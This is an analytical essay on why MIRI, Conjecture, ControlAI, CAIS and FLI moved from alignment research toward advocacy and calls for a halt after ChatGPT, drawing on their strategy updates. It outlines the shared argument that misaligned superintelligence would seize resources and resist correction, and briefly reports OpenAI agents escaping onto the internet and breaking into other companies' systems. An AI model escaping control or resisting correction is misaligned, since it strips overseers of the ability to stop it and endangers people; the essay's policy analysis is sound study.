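# Why AI Safety Organizations Turned to Policy and Public Communication After ChatGPT

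## The organizations, their work before ChatGPT, and what counts as an admission of failure

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One part of it deals with catastrophe, including human extinction. Before 2023, most people in that part of the field wrote technical papers, ran workshops and trained new researchers. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that found a mass audience within weeks. Over the next three years, several organizations that worry about catastrophe put much more of their effort into advocacy, meaning work to change what governments or the public do, such as lobbying, open letters, campaigns and popular books. Some of them eventually called for a halt, an enforced, open-ended international stop to the development of more powerful AI.

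The organizations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Conjecture and its offshoot ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A sceptic could read their change of direction as an admission that their earlier research did not work. It could also be an ordinary response to events, since many people who had ignored AI safety began to discuss it after ChatGPT. How well either explanation fits an organization depends largely on what it was doing in 2022.

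### Where the organizations started

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the five. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. This work is now called alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

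MIRI nonetheless did a fair amount of public outreach until 2012. It co-organized an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's blog posts gave rise to the community site LessWrong. In an April strategy update, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Its staff doubted that more outreach would add much, and they thought that research centers at Oxford and Cambridge, which were expanding their own outreach, had more prestige for the job. They chose mathematics over research on AI strategy because few people knew enough to do good strategy work, which made it hard to buy, whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's view of the future.

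One such problem concerned an AI that rewrites itself. The system would need to trust its successor's reasoning, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. MIRI ran small workshops on questions like this, at about $5,000 each. The program later became known as agent foundations, mathematical research on how an idealized reasoning agent should think and decide. In 2017 the staff added a more engineering-heavy line of work, and by 2020 the leadership had grown pessimistic that any of the research would succeed in time. In 2023 MIRI returned to addressing the public, which it had earlier moved away from.

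Conjecture's record was much shorter. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced the company in London in April 2022, less than eight months before ChatGPT. Most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that builds open language models, and the funding came from venture capital. The launch post, Conjecture (2022), describes a plan to pay for alignment research by selling products. The research included interpretability, or working out what the computations inside a trained network do, and a theory of language models as simulators of many text-producing processes. The founders kept their findings private unless an internal review cleared them for release. The post also describes a planned incubator for independent researchers, but no policy program.

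ControlAI did not exist before ChatGPT, so it had no research program to abandon. According to a draft Wikipedia article, its founder, Andrea Miotti, was previously Conjecture's head of strategy and governance. ControlAI describes itself as a nonprofit company in the United Kingdom and a 501(c)(4) organization in the United States, a tax status that allows far more lobbying than MIRI's 501(c)(3) status. Any change of mind happened among the people who left Conjecture's circle to build ControlAI or supported it from within that circle.

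Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. It combined its own technical research with field-building (drawing more researchers into safety work). It ran a seven-month fellowship for philosophers and prize competitions for computer scientists. It was also involved in a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The workshop's announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, set aside $50,000 for researchers who explained how their papers bore on existential risk. In November 2022, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for CAIS. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* described the center's work as "technical research and field-building". Open Philanthropy's description of its next general grant, in 2023, reads "research, field-building, and advocacy".

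That extra word overstates the break a little. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had already offered $20,000 for plain explanations of AI safety in August 2022. Its staff wrote in *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* that more public discussion could help shift the Overton window, the range of ideas and policies that people can discuss in public without being dismissed as extreme. An earlier contest for short arguments had drawn more than 800 entries. The staff also reminded entrants that broad outreach carries risks and asked anyone who planned to use the arguments in public to contact them first.

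FLI fits the picture of a research group turned campaigner hardly at all. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry gives its founders as Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, and they launched it at MIT in May 2014. FLI did pay for research, with grant programs in 2015, 2018 and 2021. But the dated list in Future of Life Institute's *Our history* consists largely of public work:

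- In 2017 it mobilized 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that has had over 100 million views.
- In 2018 it published a pledge against letting machines decide to kill.
- In June 2020 it organized an open letter urging the European Commission to plan for more capable AI and to resist industry lobbying.
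- In March 2022 Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on general-purpose AI.

The Future of Life Institute had published several open letters before, but the demand in its March 2023 letter, a six-month pause in the largest AI training runs, was new.

### The argument they share

All five organizations share roughly this worry. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all or nearly all abilities, and they may succeed. Developers adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until the system's behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they are unsure what it would pursue in situations they did not test. If its goals differ from what people want and it can out-plan them, it will have reason to secure resources and resist correction, and people may not get a second try.

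The organizations differ in how strongly they hold this view. MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome" if companies succeed before anyone has solved alignment. ControlAI writes that success "would risk our extinction as a species", without saying how likely that is. The mission statement in the Future of Life Institute's *About us* covers nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. People who reject the argument usually dispute its middle steps. They expect developers to notice bad goals in weaker systems and fix them in time, or they doubt that capable systems would seek power at all.

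For someone who accepts the argument, what to do depends on timing. Humanity survives if reliable alignment methods arrive before superintelligence does. Researchers try to develop those methods sooner, while advocates can try to delay superintelligence or make companies use whatever methods exist. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* states that "Safety progress takes time", so a successful campaign for delay makes research more valuable.

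Staff and money are limited, though, and a group needs a theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the result it wants. A group will do research if it thinks the technical problem is solvable and governments won't listen, and it will campaign if it thinks the reverse. Its people's skills also matter, as they did for MIRI in 2013. The two kinds of work can also conflict, because alignment methods are of little use unless AI companies adopt them, and a campaign against those companies may make them less willing to listen to the researchers.

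### Why so few groups tried to slow AI down

That last concern was one of many. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons people around her gave for not pursuing a slowdown. Grace worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The essay came out on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT, but it grew out of many months of conversations, so it reflects attitudes from before the public joined the discussion. Grace was critical of those attitudes, and she warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community.

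Some of the reluctance came from fear of ridicule. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that a push for regulation would fail and that AI researchers would end up seeing safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had seen similar scorn. In a remark that CAIS reprinted with its bounty, he recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field would roll their eyes at the mere idea of human-level AI and walk away.

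In the same sentence, Byrnes raises another worry, that campaigning would turn a technical subject into a fight between camps. Safety researchers were often friends with the people building AI, and some safety people saw agitating against AI progress as "defecting" on them. Others expected regulators to misunderstand the technology and write the wrong rules, or a frightened public to demand measures unrelated to the real danger.

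In August 2022, Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that proponents of AI safety had started the best AI companies, for reasons of safety, so concern about the danger had already added competitors to the race. The argument also went that if campaigners slowed anyone, they would slow American companies, probably the more careful ones, and leave the lead to somebody worse.

Grace took this objection apart with a small game. Two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth ten. On those terms building always pays. Now add a chance that building by anyone destroys both sides, so that each loses its ten units and a builder is out its one unit as well. With that chance at 50%, the expected payoffs to one side are these:

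| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each believes the other will keep to it. In Grace's payoffs, if *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which drops below zero once *p* passes 45%. Below that point, the situation is an arms race. Against a rival who builds, joining in yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so joining in stops paying only when *p* passes 90%. Grace openly made up the numbers, and nobody can derive a policy from them. But they do show that the surer people are that superintelligence would kill everyone, the less reason they have to fear losing the race, because there is less to win.

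Yudkowsky, who was about as sure as anyone, was pessimistic for a different reason. In 2022, in passages that Grace quotes, he argued that the necessary chips are everywhere and that within two years of the first company becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so restraint by the leaders would only delay the end. Grace answered that a delay of a couple of years could matter a great deal, since research continues, international relations shift and public opinion can change quickly.

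She also thought persuasion was easier than her friends believed. Her evidence came partly from a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, and partly from talks with taxi drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist. That evidence is thin, but her historical cases are stronger. Many countries have refrained from human cloning without a binding treaty, and American regulators blocked human trials of a strep A vaccine for decades while the disease killed about half a million people a year. However, most such cases involved moral disgust or a harm that people could already see, which was not true of superintelligence in 2022.

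Grace criticized a double standard among people who regarded building a perfectly benevolent superintelligence as a hard but worthy project, yet treated international coordination as a fantasy. Her essay opens with a mock dialogue in which they work on the superintelligence for 15 years, give up, and still decline to consider coordination.

She described reluctance to slow AI down, which is narrower than reluctance to speak in public. FLI had campaigned on weapons and regulation for years, and CAIS was paying for explainers before ChatGPT appeared, but few sizable organizations were asking governments to stop AI development.

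### Three readings of a change of strategy

When an organization with a research program takes up campaigning, its earlier work may have failed to achieve its purpose (a failure of results), the organization may have chosen wrongly given what it could have known at the time (an error of judgment), or an outside event may have altered which strategy was best (changed circumstances). More than one of these may be true. A failure of results does not imply an error of judgment, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Changed circumstances do not show that the earlier work was succeeding, because it may have been failing anyway.

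A hypothetical group of ten people starts looking in 2014 for a mathematical proof that a certain kind of AI will stay obedient. By 2019 they no longer believe the proof exists. They want to warn legislators, but none will see them, so they carry on with smaller research projects. In 2023 a new product frightens the public, a parliamentary committee invites them to testify, and they hire two lobbyists. They have little to lose by campaigning because their research failed, and they begin in 2023 instead of 2019 because legislators are now willing to hear them. Whether they also judged badly depends on facts the example leaves out, such as whether a colleague showed them in 2015 that no proof was possible.

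Four markers help distinguish the readings in real cases. The first is whether anyone recorded doubts before ChatGPT. MIRI's leadership had put doubts in writing by 2020, so those doubts cannot have been a reaction to ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A lack of written doubts is weaker evidence, especially at Conjecture, where the founders published only what had passed internal review.

An organization's later writing about its earlier work is more direct evidence, though it needs careful reading. MIRI now states that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". In that sentence, MIRI acknowledges that its work did not succeed but leaves open whether the staff should have done something else. The admission is also somewhat useful to MIRI as a campaigner for a halt, because the case for one looks stronger if the people who worked longest on alignment could not solve it. Pointing to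 changed circumstances is even easier for an organization, since that explanation doesn't reflect badly on anyone.

Organizations can slant their statements more easily than their actions, so it matters what happened to their research. Closing a program suggests that its leaders lost faith in it. Keeping it at the same size while hiring a press team suggests that they added communication to their existing work. Funding makes this evidence less reliable, because a group may drop good research when a grant ends or keep a weak program because donors like it.

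The last marker is whether the stated reason already held before 2022, and it is the one most likely to expose an error of judgment. If a group says in 2023 that alignment research moves too slowly to finish in time, but its staff could have seen this in 2016, the reason does not explain why the group changed course in 2023. Its staff either judged badly in 2016 or have left something out. CAIS already wanted to shift the Overton window in August 2022, so it did not discover the need for public attention after ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may well explain the scale of what followed. For MIRI the result is mixed. In 2013 it doubted that more outreach would add much, a reason that a sudden wave of public interest could overturn. But Yudkowsky's reason in 2022, that the chips are everywhere and other companies would soon catch up, was as true after ChatGPT as before it.

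## What MIRI wrote about its research and its turn to advocacy

MIRI had been doing research longer than the other organizations, and its leaders have explained their strategy in writing every few years since 2013. In 2020 they admitted that one research program had largely failed, and by 2024 they were writing that the whole field was moving too slowly to prevent disaster.

### Leaving outreach to others

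When MIRI cut its outreach in April 2013, it credited the Singularity Summit and similar work with bringing its mission to thousands of people. Its staff had been doing research, running the Summit, and teaching courses in clear thinking that they called rationality training. They handed the training to a separate organization and the Summit to Singularity University, and kept the research. Before deciding, they spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers.

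They also planned to write fewer papers explaining why AI could be dangerous. Thousands of people had read the existing ones after finding MIRI's website, but a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were forthcoming, and the staff doubted that more papers would add much. Mathematics seemed a better way to interest experts. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

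MIRI divided the open problems into math problems, which people could state precisely, and philosophy problems, such as working out what humanity values, which nobody could yet state clearly. The staff hoped the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as the idea of information did when Claude Shannon formalized it in 1948. They started with the math problems for the same reasons they had put mathematics ahead of strategy research. Those reasons were sensible for a small organization, but the problems it could state precisely weren't necessarily the ones that mattered most for safety.

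By June 2014 MIRI was more confident in this course. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) committed MIRI to cutting outreach further and leaving most of that work to research centers at Oxford and Cambridge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the author James Barrat and FLI, which had launched a month earlier. MIRI went quiet because it expected others to seek public attention, not because it thought that attention was worthless.

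### "Largely failed"

From 2017, MIRI's leaders put most of their hope in a new research program. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wanted practical foundations for AI that would make a system easier to align and did not depend on gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a model's numerical settings. His colleagues looked for new low-level methods of optimization and for parts of thinking that people could inspect directly, and they ran experiments on particular alignment problems. MIRI kept most of this work private.

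In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Malo Bourgon, then the chief operating officer, reviewed the program in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), which included a statement by Soares that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the staff had carried it out badly, the theory behind it was flawed, or the problem was just very hard.

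Poor execution would be MIRI's own fault, but people who choose well can still fail at a very hard problem. A flawed theory counts as an error of judgment only if somebody could have spotted the flaw at the start. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee, speaking personally, acknowledged that the research push had yielded essentially nothing but called it "absolutely the right bet". Outsiders can't easily check that judgment because most of the work stayed private, and Bourgon had warned in 2020 that what MIRI did publish was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

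Soares's verdict applied only to the program begun in 2017, and he and many others kept some hope in its underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's other research continued, and Bourgon named two parts of it as the most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

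Bourgon also reported that MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" from the rest of the field. They had held that view for some time, and the new admission was about their own project. Soares argued that alignment researchers had to finish before AI became as capable as people, and that a group making slow progress should drop its project for one that might finish in time. By that standard, a project could fail even if its results were correct.

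The admission brought MIRI little obvious benefit. MIRI decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the news more gently, as "less concrete progress than we expected". A group inventing a failure to justify a later campaign would be unlikely to have acted this way.

The date rules out that suspicion more firmly, since Bourgon published the update on 21 December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. But the date is also evidence that research failure alone doesn't explain the turn to advocacy. Bourgon wrote that MIRI might house a wider range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the 2017 program into later plans, all of which were research. If losing faith in the program had been enough to turn MIRI's leaders to advocacy, they could have started in 2021.

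### Two years without a main plan

MIRI's leaders instead spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. MIRI later wrote that they had supported their existing research on a smaller scale, held long discussions with others working on extinction risk, and written up many of their background views.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong whose headline announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took the essay to make three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; people should try to maximize the log odds of survival; and they should do so by thinking of their work as dying with dignity. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this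 scale, raising humanity's chance from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to about 67%, so small improvements are worth a lot of effort even when the outlook is dreadful. Ladish was willing to accept the first two claims but found the slogan depressing and thought it would sap people's motivation.

Readers at the time were unsure how seriously to take the essay, since it appeared on April Fools' Day. A MIRI colleague, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, explained that the headline and the essay's closing answer were jokes, that the pessimism was sincere, and that MIRI had not adopted the slogan as a policy. The colleague also cited a small survey from the year before, in which five MIRI researchers had put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The essay therefore expressed one man's view, and some of his colleagues were noticeably less pessimistic.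 Severe pessimism was also not new at MIRI. In 2014 the *Financial Times* had paraphrased Soares as seeing only a 5% chance that anyone would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and he still went on to lead a research institute for years.

The colleague also said that MIRI's leaders had come to put more value on candid discussion of the danger in the community around them, because they were less sure which technical work would help. This hinted at the later turn to advocacy. Later in 2022, a staff member wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could do, ideally with hundreds of people trying hundreds of approaches, even if it was no longer the best use of Yudkowsky's and Soares's own time.

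MIRI's leaders had moved part of their effort from research to communication months before ChatGPT. But they were mostly addressing people who already worked on AI safety or might join the field, and asking them for more research.

### The two reasons given in January 2024

Bourgon became chief executive in October 2023 and announced the new strategy the following January. MIRI would push for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. It would also explain its views to a broad audience, mainly to support this policy goal, and continue its research, probably at a lower priority than the other two objectives. If governments were not ready for a halt, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

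He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope for communications because its own had been moderately successful. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons.

Bourgon attributed these changes to three developments in 2023. First, GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and those staff found it more plausible that someone could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Second, the public and policymakers were more receptive to talk of extinction than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast *Bankless* was well received, and his March article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited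 page for a week. Third, leading AI scientists began to speak up. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave public warnings, and the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed CAIS's one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon added that he had sat in a US Senate forum where senators discussed the probability of doom.

Traffic to the *TIME* page is weak evidence because it shows only that people were curious, and some may have visited to mock it. The scientists' statements are stronger evidence because the scientists had something to lose by making them, and policymakers were likely to consult these scientists.

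Bourgon described the public's reaction in two different ways. He wrote that the Overton window had shifted, meaning that the world had changed, but also that people's responses had surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky had already noted in *TIME* how reasonable many non-specialists' first reactions were. The surprise leaves open the possibility that ordinary people had been ready to listen for years and that MIRI had misjudged them, as Grace's conversations with taxi drivers in 2022 also suggested. If so, MIRI could easily have found out earlier by asking. Bourgon conceded that MIRI had predicted wrongly but did not say that it should have tested the prediction.

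Bourgon wrote that MIRI had not sought a halt earlier because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to negotiate and enforce. Until recently, MIRI had "much more hope" in a solution based on alignment research, even though no one had made much progress on it. He considered policy work "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other option was even less likely to succeed.

The two reasons could work together. Suppose, for illustration, that research once had a 5% chance of averting catastrophe and a campaign for a halt had a 1% chance. If only the chance for research changed, falling to 2%, research would still be more likely to succeed. The same would be true if only the chance for the campaign changed, rising to 3%. If both changed, the campaign would be more likely to succeed, by 3% to 2%. With other starting points, either change could be enough by itself. Bourgon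 gave no such figures, so readers can't tell from the update which reason was decisive.

In the comments under the update, a MIRI staff member wrote that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. MIRI's pessimism about alignment research thus supports both its requests to governments and its own turn to advocacy.

### How far the pessimism extended

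The phrase "anyone finding technical solutions in time" covers the whole field, so the verdict is much broader than the one Soares gave in 2020. Bourgon wrote that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was either working on topics other than the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Timing also mattered. In a fall 2023 poll of MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until human-level AI was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one outlier answered 52.

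A footnote goes further than the main text, stating that Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by running a person's mind on a computer, and to leave alignment to those smarter humans. On this view, even an excellent research program run by today's researchers would probably fall short. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI differed in how much hope they had.

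One reader replied that MIRI was drawing too large a conclusion from too few attempts. The reader roughly guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. If MIRI's thinkers shared a mistaken picture of the problem, their failure would be strong evidence against that picture but weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The comparison works best for agent foundations, a theoretical field where a new concept could change everything at once. It has less force against Bourgon's worry about time, because nobody can plan when such a breakthrough will happen.

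Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, worried that if MIRI based its advocacy on alignment being very hard and alignment research then appeared to make progress, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI could lose the credibility it would need to warn about anything else. The MIRI staff member answered that an organization should lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong, and that MIRI made other points besides the difficulty of alignment.

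### The staff member who disagreed

The decision was not unanimous. In a footnote to Bourgon's statement that policy and communications would probably outrank research, a colleague identified there only as Lisa records her "dissenting perspective on this overall choice". She is presumably Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa among the six people Bourgon thanks for help with the update.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought research was its greater comparative advantage over a longer period. She wanted it to hire more people for empirical work and to aim its technical effort at questions regulators would have to answer, such as how a safety standard could use measurements of an AI system. She thought MIRI could draw on its experience in agent foundations to contribute theoretical frameworks for this. She preferred making technical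 arguments, ideally backed by experiments, to government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies over making philosophical arguments to the public. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from any large regulatory success in the next one to three years.

She thought a group with MIRI's skills should turn to a different kind of research after its main project had failed. She did not defend the 2017 program or argue that MIRI's researchers were about to solve alignment. Her argument relied on comparative advantage, an idea that had also helped persuade MIRI to choose mathematics in 2013. Bourgon's reasons for the new strategy were about which route could still work, and he said little about whether MIRI's people were suited to it.

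MIRI adopted part of what she proposed by building a technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and enforce rules on AI, for example by tracking chips. But it delivered its main message to policymakers and the public in plain and alarming terms.

### Why MIRI chose blunt language

MIRI's communications manager explained that message in May 2024. According to the strategy, MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It aims to achieve this by persuading policymakers and their staff, the advisers they rely on, especially people with national security experience, and voters, whom elected officials want to please. MIRI did not expect to win over a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it needed to. Thiergart had wanted to focus on people much like those experts.

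Several well-wishers had advised the communications manager to be more diplomatic, keep MIRI within the Overton window, and save up its credibility. The manager rejected the advice for three reasons. First, many other organizations were already building coalitions and making compromises, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so there was room for one group to be candid. Second, audiences were tired of political language and could tell when someone was trying to manipulate them. Third, and probably most important in the manager's view, MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could move anyone to do it. Legislators are used to trading and compromising, and MIRI feared that unless they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill them and their children, they would make a strong bill too weak to keep anyone alive.

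The argument is strongest for someone who already believes that partial measures are worthless. If weaker rules would reduce the danger somewhat, a group that refuses to bargain may miss the chance to get them. The manager's claim about what people say in private is also hard for outsiders to verify. MIRI accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while. Its communications team ruled out organizing protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI behavior, and was trying to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

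MIRI's communications team combined bluntness with a strict code about accuracy. Mitch, a former high school English teacher who had joined the team six months earlier, described the code in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. The team does not use arguments it considers weak, repeat claims it hasn't checked or ask for more than it wants as a bargaining position. When MIRI calls for a halt that might last decades, its staff think nothing less will do. The code slowed the team down, and Mitch found its output over those six months disappointing. He said the team was struggling to meet its own standard when writing for people who won't work through dense prose.

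A commenter under Mitch's post thought the message itself was a mistake. The commenter argued that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so MIRI would be more credible if it described that range and called for caution on that basis. A 50% chance of everyone dying, in the commenter's view, should alarm people enough. A MIRI employee, again speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a scientific consensus. This reply defends MIRI's honesty better than it defends the effectiveness of its message.

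### A wider verdict, and a book

In a December 2024 status report to donors, MIRI extended this admission to its technical work as a whole, writing that research on building safe smarter-than-human AI, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The staff now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments together suspended work on the most advanced AI. MIRI was still criticizing the pace of the research, and did not say in the report that agent foundations had produced false results or that any particular project had been a bad idea.

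In the same report, MIRI discussed a possible financial motive. Its staff thought it might be easier to raise money for the new strategy than for alignment research, because human extinction from AI had become a familiar topic and the new argument, that nobody is ready to build superintelligence and so nobody should, was much simpler. They also said it might be harder, since they didn't know whether their former donors wanted to pay for communications. A sceptic could cite the financial motive, but MIRI had lost faith in its research in 2020 and didn't need a financial reason to look for something else.

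MIRI's 2024 communications plan included a short book for general readers and a longer online reference to go with it. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, sets out the reasoning. It restates in strong terms the worry that the five organizations share, that superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals and that building it with them would be lethal. It concludes that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

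This argument uses the failure of alignment research as a premise. The book needs to show only that nobody is close to achieving alignment, not that it is impossible. A critic could treat MIRI's long and unsuccessful effort as a reason to consult researchers with a better record.

MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising post that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and that some reviewers had called it essential while others had dismissed it. The staff wrote that members of Congress had told them the book affected their thinking, but that it was too early to judge its impact with confidence. MIRI had never meant to profit from the book, and producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned. The governance team published a draft treaty to coincide with the launch. For 2026, the communications team planned to write less new material and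 to help people who were already warning their own audiences.

On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) published the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. It began its review of the year with AI agents that could automate hours of programming, then covered the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI agents that had got out onto the internet and later broken into other companies' systems. Its evidence for danger came from what deployed and experimental systems had done, whereas in 2024 MIRI had relied on what researchers had been unable to do.

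Soares was still pessimistic. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left. If he stopped paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account, around 2016 for this reason, he was already planning for an early end while MIRI was starting its most ambitious research program.

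### How MIRI later described its own past

In its December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that its "main focus from 2000 to ~2022 was on technical research" to make superintelligence safe. Bourgon's account in January 2024 was more complicated:

| Years | MIRI's main focus, as Bourgon described it |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 to about 2003 | Bringing about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
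| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, and giving the young alignment field a good start |
| 2017 to 2020 | The engineering-heavy program |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for new plans, with research on a smaller scale |

Based on these dates, technical research was MIRI's main focus for roughly 11 of the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. For the first few years MIRI was trying to speed up the technology it now wants to halt, and in a 2013 post it called public outreach "a major focus" of the period before the post. The December 2024 report came closer to this account. In it MIRI said that technical questions had been its focus for "most" of its history, that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and that it began shifting to public work and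 governance research in 2023.

A sentence near the top of a fundraising appeal has to be short, and MIRI's fuller histories are still online, but the short version leaves out two things that matter for judging the change. One is MIRI's outreach before 2013. MIRI had done such work, decided that more of it would add little, and returned to it ten years later. Leaving this out makes the campaign look like the first public outreach by lifelong researchers.

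The other is the gap between 2020 and 2023. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project in 2020, and when ChatGPT was released in 2022 they still had no replacement they believed in. But MIRI's April 2024 newsletter presented the shift as news from that year's strategy update, and the 2025 post extends the research period to about 2022. Someone who read only those two would think MIRI was busy with alignment research until ChatGPT made advocacy possible.

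## What Conjecture and ControlAI wrote about research, regulation and campaigning

MIRI's leaders called their 2017 program a failure after about three years of work. Conjecture's founders reached a similar conclusion about their early research after eight months and published it on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Conjecture's first review of its own work

Conjecture's founders wrote in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They judged each project by whether it had made a catastrophe less likely, so even popular work fell short.

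Conjecture's interpretability team had argued that the basic unit of a neural network may be a polytope, a region of the network's internal activity, rather than a single neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the team found that polytopes did so less. But the finding did not give anyone a better way to interpret a network, and the founders called its practical value negligible. Many people had liked the theory that language models are simulators, but experienced alignment researchers did not find it helpful. The incubator had five participants and did not produce the radically different research agendas the founders wanted, so they had no plans to run it again.

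The founders also admitted mistakes in how they had run their research company. They had spent months making their research easy for funders to follow, and they had over-polished their work partly to avoid embarrassment, which they called "a bad policy". They also thought they should have built products earlier. Their remedies were all ways to run the company better. They settled on a single agenda, shortened their experiments, promised to publish sooner and advertised at least nine jobs. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), Ben Pace appreciated that they had separated work they liked from work that made progress.

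At first, Conjecture wrote little about government. When it announced its launch in April 2022, its founders already expected advanced AI to arrive soon and to come from current methods, but they did not discuss regulation. By November they regretted having dismissed coordination as impractical, though by coordination they meant workshops with other labs, public debates between researchers, and long conversations with machine learning experts who had never heard a strong technical case for alignment. They had grown more hopeful because other alignment researchers had "consistently been acting in good faith".

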